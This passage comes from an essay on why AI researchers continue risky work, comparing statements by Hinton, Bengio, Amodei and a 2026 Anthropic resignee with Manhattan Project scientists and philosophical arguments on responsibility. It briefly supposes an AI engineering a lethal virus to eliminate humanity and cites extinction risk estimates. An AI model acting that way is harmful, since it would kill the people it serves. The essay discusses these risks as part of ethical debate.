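To fill this gap, a survey would have to ask each researcher how large she thinks the risk is, whether her own work adds to it, what attracts her to that work and what would make her stop. Analysts could then compare respondents who give the same risk estimate and do equally risky work, but differ in how fascinating they find their work. If curiosity weakens restraint, the most fascinated should be the least willing to stop.

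## What do AI researchers say keeps them working?

A few prominent AI researchers have publicly explained why they do their work. Geoffrey Hinton gave the answer closest to Oppenheimer's. He is a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, the programs loosely modelled on the brain that underlie today's AI.

### "The prospect of discovery is too sweet"

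In 2015 Hinton, then working for Google, gave the main talk at a Royal Society meeting in London. Afterwards he talked to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had warned in his book *Superintelligence* that AI might wipe out humanity. Raffi Khatchadourian heard the conversation and describes it in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Hinton said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

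Hinton's remark is in some ways better evidence of curiosity than the recollections from Los Alamos, because he was talking about work he was still doing, not work from 35 years earlier, and he set aside more respectable reasons he could have given. Like Oppenheimer, he carried on even though he saw the problem. He had just named a serious harm, so the attraction of the work had not blinded him to it, as Heather Douglas might have predicted.

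But Hinton was also borrowing a famous line. He told the New York Times in 2023 that when people used to ask how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about technical sweetness. He may have kept using this stock reply because it was witty, so it tells us less about his motives than a fresh answer would. It is still some evidence, because he could have chosen a more flattering reply.

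Hinton was originally curious about the brain. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, an interview linked to a 2025 conference, he says a school friend told him that memories might be spread over many brain cells. He says his mission in life was always to understand how the brain learns, but he thinks he "sort of failed at that" and describes today's AI as a side effect of the attempt. Hinton tested his ideas about learning by building networks that learned, so better ideas led to more capable networks, even though understanding how brains learn doesn't require a powerful machine.

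Curiosity explains Hinton's early career well. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, writes that Hinton spent three decades as a professor in an unglamorous field that most researchers considered mildly interesting at best and a waste of time at worst. He had little prospect of getting rich from it, and no companies were racing to develop the technology. But in this period, when curiosity most clearly drove him, he also had few scruples for it to overcome. When he watched *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that the film's world-destroying AI was a neural network, because it made the technology look promising.

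### A danger decades away

Hinton also told Bostrom in 2015 that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070," when he would be about 122. Rothman writes that Hinton saw himself as contributing to a project that might succeed a century later, after his death. In 2023 Hinton said that until recently he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

This belief is a rival explanation for his conduct. A researcher who expects the danger to arrive long after his death may keep working even if the problem is dull, much as physicists before 1938 saw no need for restraint over a weapon they thought impractical. Later events favour this explanation. In 2022 Hinton watched Google and OpenAI build much larger systems and began to suspect that they were in some ways better than the brain. By the following spring he was warning the public. If curiosity had been his main reason for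 working, it should have been strongest then, because his networks were finally doing what he had always hoped.

Hinton's departure from Google is a poor test, though, because it doesn't show what he would have done at 50. He told TMTPost that he had always planned to retire at 75 and only timed his exit so that he could speak freely, and that he is now "a bit old" for research.

His belief that the danger was far off also can't explain everything he said to Bostrom. The harm he named was political abuse, and he believed that agencies such as America's National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. He still gave discovery as his reason for doing the research.

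He may have thought that nothing could be done. He told Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". Earlier that day Bostrom had complained to the audience about people who think controlling AI is probably hopeless and people who think it will be easy, because both views imply that no effort is needed now. A researcher who expects governments to misuse AI whatever he does has less reason to give up work he enjoys.

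### How Hinton's explanation changed

By 2023 Hinton had stopped quoting Oppenheimer. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have. In 2025 he told TMTPost that without him AI might have arrived a week or two later.

Even if one person's refusal makes no difference, that argument can hardly be why Hinton began working on neural networks. He took them up as a graduate student in 1972, when few researchers believed in them, so he was not trying to do it before someone else did. He himself introduced the argument as a reason not to feel guilty afterwards.

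In the same interview, Hinton distinguished guilty regret, which is for doing something you knew was wrong at the time, from hindsight regret, which comes from learning later how things turned out. He said he had no guilty regret, because when he started he believed AI would mostly do good, for example in health care and education. He said he would make the same choices again knowing only what he knew then.

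This is plausible for the 1970s but harder to reconcile with 2015, when he told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, then stayed at Google for another eight years. Perhaps he thought the benefits would outweigh the abuse, but he didn't say so to Bostrom and instead dismissed "the usual arguments". The 2015 remark is better evidence of what he felt then, because he made it at the time and had less to answer for.

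By 2026 Hinton was mostly explaining other people's behaviour. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports a talk in New York in which Hinton blamed a "competitive race between companies" to make the smartest possible AI. Hinton said that if he had stock options and wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly, he would "just build a huge computer and get on with it", but that someone interested in the future of humanity would try many different approaches in the hope of developing AI that cared about people. Asked how he compared with Oppenheimer, he joked that Oppenheimer never got the Nobel Prize in physics. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent.

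Over eleven years, Hinton first attributed his work to his own curiosity, then said that someone else would have done it if he hadn't, and later pointed to the competition and money driving other people. The field also changed during that time, and he moved from building AI to warning about it.

### Yoshua Bengio looked away

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and another pioneer of neural networks, has described in posts and talks how he used to look away from the risks of AI. In *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, Witt (2025) reports that Bengio said in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping when he thought about the future. He especially feared that an AI would engineer a lethal virus to eliminate humanity.

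Hinton could name a danger when Bostrom asked him, and he kept working anyway. A researcher who looks away instead avoids weighing the danger at all, though he must have some idea of what he would see. He can be intensely curious about how a network learns without wanting to know where it will lead. Bengio's account fits the idea of Russell Golman, George Loewenstein and their colleagues that people avoid unpleasant facts.

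Bengio's account helps explain how a thoughtful person can go for years without confronting a risk, but it doesn't show whether he was most reluctant to give up his curiosity or something else. People look away to protect many things, including their reputation, their students' prospects and their belief that they have spent their lives well.

### Jacob Coxon's answer

Hinton and Bengio did most of their work before many people thought AI could threaten humanity. Researchers at today's frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, don't have that excuse. Jacob Coxon resigned from one of these labs, Anthropic, on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

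Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He then asked of people who say their technology could kill everyone, "why are they still building it?" He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed what is at stake. People at Anthropic, in his view, understand the stakes well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first despite the risk.

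If he is right, the two groups need different reasons to stop. People who have not absorbed the stakes resemble Richard Feynman, who said he simply didn't think, and getting them to think might persuade them. That wouldn't work on the people at Anthropic, because they have already thought about the stakes. They would need good evidence that their rivals were slowing down too, or would behave responsibly if they won.

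Coxon did not mention curiosity in his posts. He explained why his colleagues did the work, but not why he had done it himself for three years, although he may have known about the danger all along. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports that he came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, long before he entered the field. He was much better placed than a journalist to explain his colleagues' reasons, but he didn't know both companies equally well. In *Scoop*, an interview with Coxon for Axios, Mills (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so most of his three years must have been at OpenAI.

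He told Mills that Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they start to own their shares, so leaving after four also cost him money. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He made the kind of sacrifice that his stated reason requires, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he also suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would presumably make those shares worth less.

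Mills also asked Coxon about the pressure to race. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because people under such pressure have to cut corners. He added that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead.

Albert Bandura warned that people who already favour a weapon are likely to overestimate the threat that justifies it. If Anthropic's staff similarly exaggerate how reckless or how close their rivals are, competition is partly a real pressure and partly a rationalization for continuing, and they have some other motive. That motive might be fascination with the work, but it might equally be money, loyalty to colleagues or the hope of doing good.

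### People who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon, replying "Jacob is correct here" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that two current Anthropic employees replied to Coxon in agreement.

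Stanciuc reads the exchange as a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone, because stopping would leave the lead to whoever worries least. That may well be Hubinger's view, but he didn't mention rivals in the reply Stanciuc quotes. His job suggests a simpler reason for staying. He works on the problem he says Anthropic has not solved, so the more he fears AI, the more important his work must seem to him. A pretraining researcher can't say quite the same, since his work makes the models more capable. He can only argue that a careful company needs strong models to have any influence, which depends on there being a race with rivals.

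In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the danger of AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei calls what is coming a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). This is close to the technological imperative, the idea that what can be built will be built. On that view, a company can influence how powerful AI arrives but not whether it does.

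According to Quartz's summary, Amodei argues that the prize is so "glittering", and its strategic value so obvious, that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. Freeman Dyson also spoke of the glitter of nuclear weapons, but he meant what draws a scientist to the weapons themselves. Quartz is describing the rewards of winning, which can attract a company even if its researchers find the work tedious.

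Amodei called for a slowdown that September. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws for all frontier labs, including government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The proposal fits what Coxon wrote about Anthropic, since someone kept from slowing down mainly by the fear of losing to a rival will ask for rules that bind the rival too. It would also suit someone who wants to continue the work, because a delay that short would not end it.

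Many employees had asked for something similar before Coxon resigned. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People who kept working for fear of a rival would want this, while people who kept working mainly out of curiosity would have little reason to want anyone to slow them down. The letter is therefore some evidence for the race as a motive, though not much, because signing required little and committed nobody to stopping first.

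In November 2026 Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others said training should stop. The report suggests that concern at OpenAI was more widespread by then than Coxon's description implied, and that some people who think training should stop still work for companies that are doing it. Robert Wilson and his colleagues at Los Alamos were in a similar position after their meeting in early 1945.

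### Which motives do researchers claim for themselves?

People explain their own conduct differently from other people's, so it matters who is talking:

| Motive | Researchers speaking for themselves | People speaking about others |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Hinton in 2015 | Nobody in the 2026 statements above |
| The race | Amodei and the signers of the July letter, by implication | Coxon on Anthropic, Hinton on the companies |
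| Safety from within | Hubinger, by implication | Coxon on Anthropic |
| Expected benefits | Hinton on his early career, Demis Hassabis in 2015 | Hardly anyone |
| Money | Nobody | Hinton on people with stock options |
| Disbelief in the danger, or in its nearness | Hinton until about 2022, Yann LeCun | Coxon on OpenAI |

The race to build more capable AI is the most common explanation in 2026, but most of the direct statements come from people describing someone else's motives. Researchers told Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, that the leading companies were too focused on this race while safety fell behind. They were criticising the companies, not explaining their own work. The Spectator claims that the "giant egos" of Silicon Valley's leaders convince them that only they can control a superintelligence, so they had better build it first. It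 adds that they are "probably telling themselves" that someone else will build it if they don't.

The word "probably" shows that this is a guess, though Coxon reported much the same belief from inside Anthropic. He described it as a sense of responsibility rather than vanity. The two are hard to separate, because believing that nobody else can be trusted with a technology requires a high opinion of oneself. Dyson might have seen in this belief the "technical arrogance" he saw in weapons designers.

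Researchers talk much more readily about benefits. At the same Royal Society meeting in 2015, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind described its mission as solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else". He spoke of artificial scientists that would help with climate change, disease and poverty. Bostrom, the best-known critic in the room, told the audience that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. He wanted people to build AI carefully rather than not build it at all.

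Hassabis and his colleagues did foresee some harm. When they sold DeepMind to Google, they made it a condition that nobody would use its work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board would oversee the research as it came closer to its goal. Neither condition stopped the research. Belief in the benefits also doesn't explain the hurry. A researcher who wants AI to cure diseases has a reason to build it, but she could accept a delay that made a catastrophe less likely, unless she thinks too many patients would die in the meantime.

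Unsurprisingly, nobody in the table says they work for money. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when Coxon resigned, so employees with shares stood to gain a good deal from staying. Coxon's decision shows that money doesn't keep everyone from leaving. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, presumably long enough to own their shares. That doesn't prove they waited for the money, but it makes their departures weaker evidence that money doesn't keep researchers in their jobs.

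Money can also drive the field without any individual being greedy. Bostrom told The New Yorker that a one per cent improvement in a book-recommendation algorithm is worth a great deal to Amazon. If every small improvement is profitable, companies will fund the next one and hire people to make it. A researcher they hire may care only about the puzzle, but their funding determines which puzzles she can work on and how large a computer she gets.

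### Researchers who reject the premise

Some researchers need no special reason to continue, because they don't think the danger is real. Yann LeCun, a former student of Hinton's who was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding his own company, is probably the best known. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) reports that LeCun has argued that researchers understand their models well enough for humanity not to worry about large, dark surprises.

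Wright objects that the recent history of AI is full of surprises. Language models learned to write computer code and infer what people are thinking, and engineers developed these abilities further only after they had appeared as by-products of training. This is a good reply to a claim about prediction, but it doesn't show that LeCun's confidence is insincere. If he believes what he says, he has no reason to hold back. He may also have been drawn to AI by the same curiosity as Hinton, in which case the difference between them now is how dangerous they think it is.

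The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes a different part of Hinton's case, the claim that researchers are creating new beings. Lichtenberg reports Marcus's reply that they are creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg thinks that much of the urgency would disappear if Hinton were wrong about this. Some of it would, but a system without experiences could still do harm, for example by designing the lethal virus that Bengio fears.

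In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball objects to the terms of the debate. He thinks the AI industry has imposed the story that its products could destroy humanity, and that journalists repeat it because they assume the people who make the technology must know best. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who has lamented how news coverage constructs expertise. He says the companies imply that AI is so dangerous because it is the product of their special genius, and combine this with a story in which technical progress is practically a law of nature.

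If Ball is right, we should be careful with almost every statement about the race. "We know it could kill everyone, but others would build it anyway" makes the speaker sound both powerful and blameless. Amodei's word "inevitable" is the kind of language Ball has in mind. The Associated Press also notes that sceptics see the warnings as a way of making the products seem all-powerful, although Coxon denied they were a "marketing stunt".

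The events of September 2026 don't fit a simple version of this criticism, in which the companies are merely pretending. Coxon gave up his shares, and a company that wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to have its head of alignment science announce that it had no plan. Ball, however, writes that the companies have been so successful that they now seem to believe the myth themselves, which would make it a rationalization rather than a lie.

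His own examples weaken his argument. He points out that the warnings are old and mentions Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. None of them ran a company that sold AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the work. The industry did not invent the warnings, though it may have found them useful. We also can't learn how dangerous AI is by asking who benefits from the warnings.

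### Curiosity and the race in 2026

Prominent researchers now rarely cite curiosity as a reason dangerous AI work continues. Hinton gave it as his own reason in 2015, but by 2023 he had stopped quoting Oppenheimer on "technically sweet" problems. Coxon said Anthropic continues because of the AI race, and Hinton said the same of AI companies in general. Neither explanation mentioned curiosity.

Part of the change in the reasons researchers give probably reflects a real change in their circumstances. In 2015 Hinton expected AI no sooner than 2070, so he had no reason to say that a rival would build it the next year. Today a few companies compete to release the most capable model, and a researcher who stops work on one can expect a competitor to release a similar model within months.

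But people are also answering a different question. Bostrom asked one scientist, Hinton, why he did his research, at the end of a conference. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks why we are racing towards a technology that its own builders believe could destroy us. That question already presupposes a race, and an employee who told the public that she helped to build such a technology because it was fascinating would cause an outcry. Hinton could make his remark with an awkward smile because hardly anyone outside the room was worried. Curiosity may therefore be as common in the laboratories as ever, but harder to admit.

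Curiosity and fear of a rival can also motivate the same researcher. Fear explains why she doesn't stop, but it seldom explains why she chose this field over another or why she works on it at weekends. If she enjoys the work, she has less reason to check whether the rival is as close as her colleagues say. An agreement that verifiably slowed every company would help separate the two motives. Researchers who had kept going only out of fear should welcome it, while those most fascinated by the work should be the first to find fault with it.

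## Are the usual reasons for going ahead good ones?

A scientist's argument for going ahead may be good or bad, whether or not the main motive is curiosity. Scientists have usually defended dangerous work by arguing that finding things out is good in itself, that they only make discoveries and others decide how to use them, or that somebody else would do the work anyway.

### Finding out as a duty

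Less than three months after Hiroshima, Robert Oppenheimer (1945), in *The fix we are in*, told the Association of Los Alamos Scientists that they had built the bomb because it was "an organic necessity". He said scientists cannot stop such a thing because they believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power to control it.

Edward Teller presented this belief as a duty. In February 1955 he published "The Work of Many People" in *Science*, hoping to reconcile physicists who had fallen out over the hydrogen bomb. He wrote that scientists would betray the tradition of Western civilization if they shied away from exploring the limits of human achievement. Galison and Bernstein quote his conclusion: "It is our specific duty as scientists to explore and to explain."

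Oppenheimer's "cannot" is too strong, since Joseph Rotblat was a scientist and he stopped. The claim about value is harder to answer. Knowledge does seem worth having for its own sake, and nobody can foresee most of its uses. *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), gives the best examples for this view, which Kitcher goes on to criticise. Abstract work on computation led to the internet, and breeding experiments on fruit flies led to medical genetics. If we can't tell whether a discovery will do more good than harm, we may as well decide by the value of the knowledge itself.

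But Oppenheimer's speech also gives a good reason to doubt that this argument covers the bomb. He told his audience that the bomb was a development that involved no revolutionary ideas, and that he didn't feel any of them had learned very much from the work "in a deep sense". If he was right, the value of knowledge can justify the physics that came before Los Alamos, but hardly the two years of engineering there. He also had to appeal to the value of power, which depends on who holds it. He spoke of giving power to "mankind at large", but in November 1945 only one government had the bomb.

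He ended the speech by reminding the scientists that "we are men, too" and that the value of science must lie in the world of men. On that view, a discovery loses some of its value if it does people great harm.

### Kitcher's limits on free inquiry

Kitcher begins his case with limits that everyone accepts. We could learn a great deal about heredity by breeding children in pure lines and raising them in controlled surroundings, but nobody thinks we should, which shows that we already rank some things above knowledge.

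He then imagines research that reveals how to cook broccoli, bananas and bluefish into an explosive far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. Anyone could follow the recipe, and it would have no other use. Even people who believe in free inquiry would probably agree that a scientist should leave that question alone. They would add that such cases are very rare, because the consequences of research are almost always unpredictable.

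No one can predict where early research will lead. A physicist studying the nucleus in 1930 had no way of knowing what would come of it, but everyone who worked on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 knew what it was for. Unpredictability becomes a weaker defence as a project approaches its goal, when, according to George Loewenstein's theory, curiosity is also strongest.

Kitcher also points out that scientists look for truths that matter, not just any truth. Time, money and talent are limited, so whoever picks one question neglects others. A physicist who gives up a weapon problem to study stars is still searching for truth. Teller's duty to explore therefore can't oblige anyone to explore a particular thing unless there is a further reason why it matters more than the alternatives.

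Kitcher's most detailed argument concerns research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less suited to some desirable role. Suppose the evidence is so unclear that a careful judge would give the hypothesis a probability of about 0.5. Many people already half believe it, so they treat the same evidence as near proof, and the government cuts the programmes that help the group. If the evidence had pointed towards equality, little would have changed. The group can therefore lose from the research but is very unlikely to gain. Kitcher thinks our duty to protect people who are already worse off is much clearer than our duty to seek the truth, and concludes that scientists should not do such research.

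Kitcher bases this argument on John Stuart Mill, the best-known defender of free expression. Mill wanted open debate because it helps people choose how to live. Kitcher argues that if certain research makes that harder for the people with the fewest choices, its defenders can't appeal to Mill.

*Two Millian Arguments* proposes that free critical dialogue of the kind the philosopher Helen Longino describes could meet Kitcher's worry without restricting inquiry. This might work when the harm comes from people believing a badly supported conclusion, because critics can correct it. It wouldn't work for Kitcher's simple example, the explosive, whose recipe is dangerous because it is correct. Weapons research, including work on the bomb, is more like the explosive than like his more elaborate example, the study of group differences.

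Kitcher shows that there is no general duty to find out, but he does not want the state to ban the research he criticises. He expects that people would take a ban as proof that the authorities were hiding an unwelcome truth. That objection is weaker against a ban on weapons research, although such a ban might reveal that there was something to find. Kitcher also does not expect scientists to restrain themselves, because those drawn to a subject will find ways to deny that his conditions apply to it.

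### Leaving the decision to others

Teller also argued for a division of labour. Galison and Bernstein quote him as saying that scientists should find out how the laws of nature can serve the human will, while others decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb and how to use it. In 1955 he added that, beyond exploring and explaining, scientists had no greater responsibility than other citizens. He was confident that the people would be good and wise enough to control whatever scientists invented.

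Stanislaw Ulam, the mathematician who worked out the successful hydrogen bomb design with Teller in early 1951, defended his own part more modestly. He wrote in his memoir *Adventures of a Mathematician* (1976) that he had never had doubts about purely theoretical work and did not think it immoral to calculate physical phenomena. He argued that even the purest mathematics can have terrible consequences, yet nobody concludes that calculus is bad.

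There is a serious democratic case for this view. Nobody elected the physicists, and if they refused to build whatever they disliked, a few hundred specialists could overrule a government. They also had no special gift for political judgement. Enrico Fermi recommended work on the hydrogen bomb in 1944, opposed it after Hiroshima, supported it again by early 1947 and called it "an evil thing" in October 1949. He worked on it after President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead. Some of these changes were reasonable responses to events, but they aren't evidence that physicists knew better than everyone else.

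Ulam's defence fits his calculations better than his invention. In 1950 he and Fermi calculated whether the hydrogen fuel in the existing design would keep burning once an atomic bomb had set it off, and the results were so discouraging that Hans Bethe thought nearly any scientist would have given up the programme. An honest calculation can therefore count against a weapon as well as for it. But Ulam then proposed using one explosion to compress the fuel for another, and the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) identifies high compression through such staging as his contribution. This invention had one obvious application, whereas calculus has thousands that its inventors could not have listed.

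Albert Einstein rejected the idea that scientists had no greater responsibility than anyone else. Galison and Bernstein report him saying that scientists and engineers carry "a particularly heavy responsibility" because the development of weapons of mass destruction depends on their work. A physicist who opposes a bomb can vote and protest like any other citizen, but can also refuse to build it, and someone with more power to prevent a harm usually has more responsibility for it. Physicists don't have to be wiser than voters to be responsible for their own actions.

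### Heather Douglas's choice

*The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas, 2003) gives the most careful reply to the division-of-labour argument. Douglas accepts that a job can sometimes relieve people of ordinary duties. A defence lawyer who learns of a client's past crime need not report it, although the rest of us should. This exemption works only because the legal system gives other people, such as the police and the prosecution, the job of uncovering crimes, and science gives nobody a comparable job.

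Douglas also doesn't think outsiders could easily fill it. During the work, often only the scientists understand what might go wrong. Before the first bomb test, somebody wondered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Bethe investigated and found that it was impossible. A politician could not have done that calculation, and probably would not have thought of the danger. Scientists also make many small choices that never appear in the published paper, such as how to treat an ambiguous result.

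Society could relieve scientists of this responsibility by putting overseers in every laboratory, with the power to change each decision as it came up. Scientists would then lose most of their freedom to direct their own work. Douglas concludes that if they want to keep that freedom, they must think about the consequences themselves.

She holds them to the same standards as a farmer who burns brush off a field in a dry summer. He is negligent if he never thinks about the fire spreading, and reckless if he knows it may spread and lights it anyway without a good enough reason. By his own account, Richard Feynman was closer to negligence when he failed to reconsider after Germany's defeat. Colleagues who saw the moral question and postponed it until after the test were reckless if the risk was unjustified, but not if the bomb was the best way to end the war.

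Douglas's argument is therefore a good reply to scientists who say that thinking about the consequences isn't their job, but not to those who have thought about them and decided to go ahead. She says so herself, and expects the vast majority of research to continue. Her example of the atmosphere is also unusually favourable to her argument, because the danger was a question of physics. Bethe was much less qualified to predict how Stalin would respond to an American hydrogen bomb. Scientists probably have a special duty to look for technical dangers. When the dangers are political, their duty may be to alert people who can judge them better.

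People can only decide such questions if they can hear about them, though, and in 1949 most could not. Galison and Bernstein describe a largely secret debate, in which an order from Truman stopped physicists from taking their case to the public. Teller's confidence that the people would control the bomb makes little sense if nobody asks them whether to build it. He also took part in the decision himself instead of leaving it to the public, by lobbying for the bomb and recruiting physicists to work on it. He later lobbied successfully for a second weapons laboratory.

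In Teller's favour, Galison and Bernstein conclude that Truman and his Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, made the basic decision without being swayed by scientists on either side. But physicists came up with the idea of the weapon and kept it alive for seven years before it reached the president, probably for the first time, in 1949.

More recent writers have tried to keep a division of labour without excusing anyone from responsibility. Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, argues that individual scientists may not know how to rank their duty to produce knowledge against their duty to society, but that research groups can reconcile the two collectively. A laboratory could have some members pursue a result while others look for the harm it might do. Those looking for harm would provide the missing check, provided they had the authority to stop the work. But a group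 can also make it easier for each member to assume that someone else is worrying about harm, which Albert Bandura called diffusion of responsibility.

### "Someone else will do it"

Geoffrey Hinton called the replaceability argument "the normal excuse". The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (published in Polish as Glover 2003, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he turns the job down someone else will take it.

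Glover points out that an applicant for work as a hired killer or gas chamber supervisor could make the same argument, since someone else is always willing to do the job. Most people refuse to take the argument seriously in those cases. But anyone who judges actions by their results will find it hard to dismiss, because if the same people die whoever does the job, it seems not to matter who does it.

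People often confuse this argument with the claim that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers that claim with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The following week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit feels innocent, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a researcher who does one per cent of the work on a weapon can't treat her share of the harm as zero.

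The bandit example doesn't settle the question of replacement, however. If one bandit stays at home, each villager keeps a bean, but if the weapons scientist stays at home, someone else does his share. Glover also doubts that it helps to ask "What if everyone refused?" A fair version of that question would have to describe the scientist's situation fully, including the equally qualified person waiting to take the job, and that would leave us with the original question.

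He finds a better answer in the side effects of refusing. The scientist could do something useful instead, while the person who takes the job might not have done useful work otherwise. Refusing on principle may make such research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to deceive people every day, and may find it hard to keep that habit out of the rest of his life. Small effects can also build on each other. Resignations from a laboratory could spread as a currency sell-off does, when early sales make others lose confidence and sell too.

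But Glover admits that side effects don't always decide the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospect of work may influence nobody by refusing, and his children will suffer for it.

Some people would refuse anyway. Glover calls their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that such people may keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it. He discusses a case invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor refuses, nineteen people die whom he could have saved.

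The weapons scientist's case is different because, if someone exactly like him would take the job, his choice makes no difference to the victims. The replaceability argument can therefore show at most that refusing is pointless, not that he ought to accept. To defend taking the job, he needs another reason, such as his family's income or the belief that he would do it more safely than the next person.

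### Was Teller replaceable?

Physicists have disagreed about how replaceable even a famous colleague was. In 1952 Bethe wrote that the Teller–Ulam design came from "a series of accidents" and a moment of inspiration that nobody could have predicted. But in 1955 Teller presented it as a natural consequence of earlier ideas.

Both men had reasons for their positions. If the idea needed a genius, Los Alamos could not have found it sooner by trying harder, and Oppenheimer's critics were wrong to accuse him of delaying the bomb. If it followed naturally from earlier work, the laboratory could have found it years before, as Teller believed. Galison and Bernstein note the irony that Teller's opponents stressed his genius while Teller denied that the idea had required it.

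Their dispute also affects how much blame Teller deserves. On Bethe's account, Teller could have delayed the hydrogen bomb considerably by staying at home, so he bears much of the responsibility for it. On Teller's own account, somebody else would soon have had the idea, so he deserves less blame but also less credit. A scientist who argues this way can't also claim to have been indispensable. Teller was consistent when his article named 51 scientists who had contributed, and Time's *The Work of Many Men* quotes him as saying that he received "certainly too much credit and perhaps too much blame". But the American Nuclear Society describes how he played down Ulam's part as he grew older.

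Soviet physicists tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the first American test of one. This suggests that Teller and Ulam were replaceable within a few years. But the Soviet physicists already knew that such a bomb could work, which may have encouraged them to keep looking for a design.

"Within a few years" is also very different from "at once". In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, they could not prevent it and could only "retard its completion by some years". He meant this as a reason to go ahead, but someone who thought the world needed time to agree on controls could have read it as a reason to stop.

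### What a week's delay is worth

Even a short delay to work that might cause a global catastrophe can save many lives in expectation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one researcher's refusal to join a project delays a dangerous result by a week, because her employer needs time to replace her. Suppose also that each week's delay cuts the chance of killing all 8 billion people alive by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. Her refusal then saves an expected 80,000 lives (8 billion ÷ 100,000).

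She will almost certainly never save anyone by refusing. With these numbers, the chance that the delay changes nothing is 99,999 in 100,000. The figure of 80,000 comes from the 1 in 100,000 chance that the delay prevents an enormous disaster.

The assumed benefit of a week's delay is modest. At that rate, a year's delay would reduce the risk by 0.052 percentage points. That is only about a hundredth of the total risk if the total is 5 per cent, the median answer in Katja Grace's 2023 survey. But a week's delay saves lives only if somebody uses it to make the project less dangerous, for example by finding a flaw or negotiating an agreement.

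Her replacement can also reverse the result. Suppose he is less careful than she is, and his presence on the project raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.003 percentage points. The delay lowers it by 0.001 points, so her refusal raises the risk by 0.002 points overall, which amounts to 160,000 more expected deaths.

| What follows if she refuses | Change in the risk, in percentage points | Expected lives saved |
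|---|---|---|
| An equally careful person starts the same day | 0 | 0 |
| An equally careful person starts, and the project loses a week | −0.001 | 80,000 |
| A less careful person starts, and the project loses a week | +0.002 | −160,000 |
| The same, but she does safety work that cuts the risk by 0.004 points | −0.002 | 160,000 |

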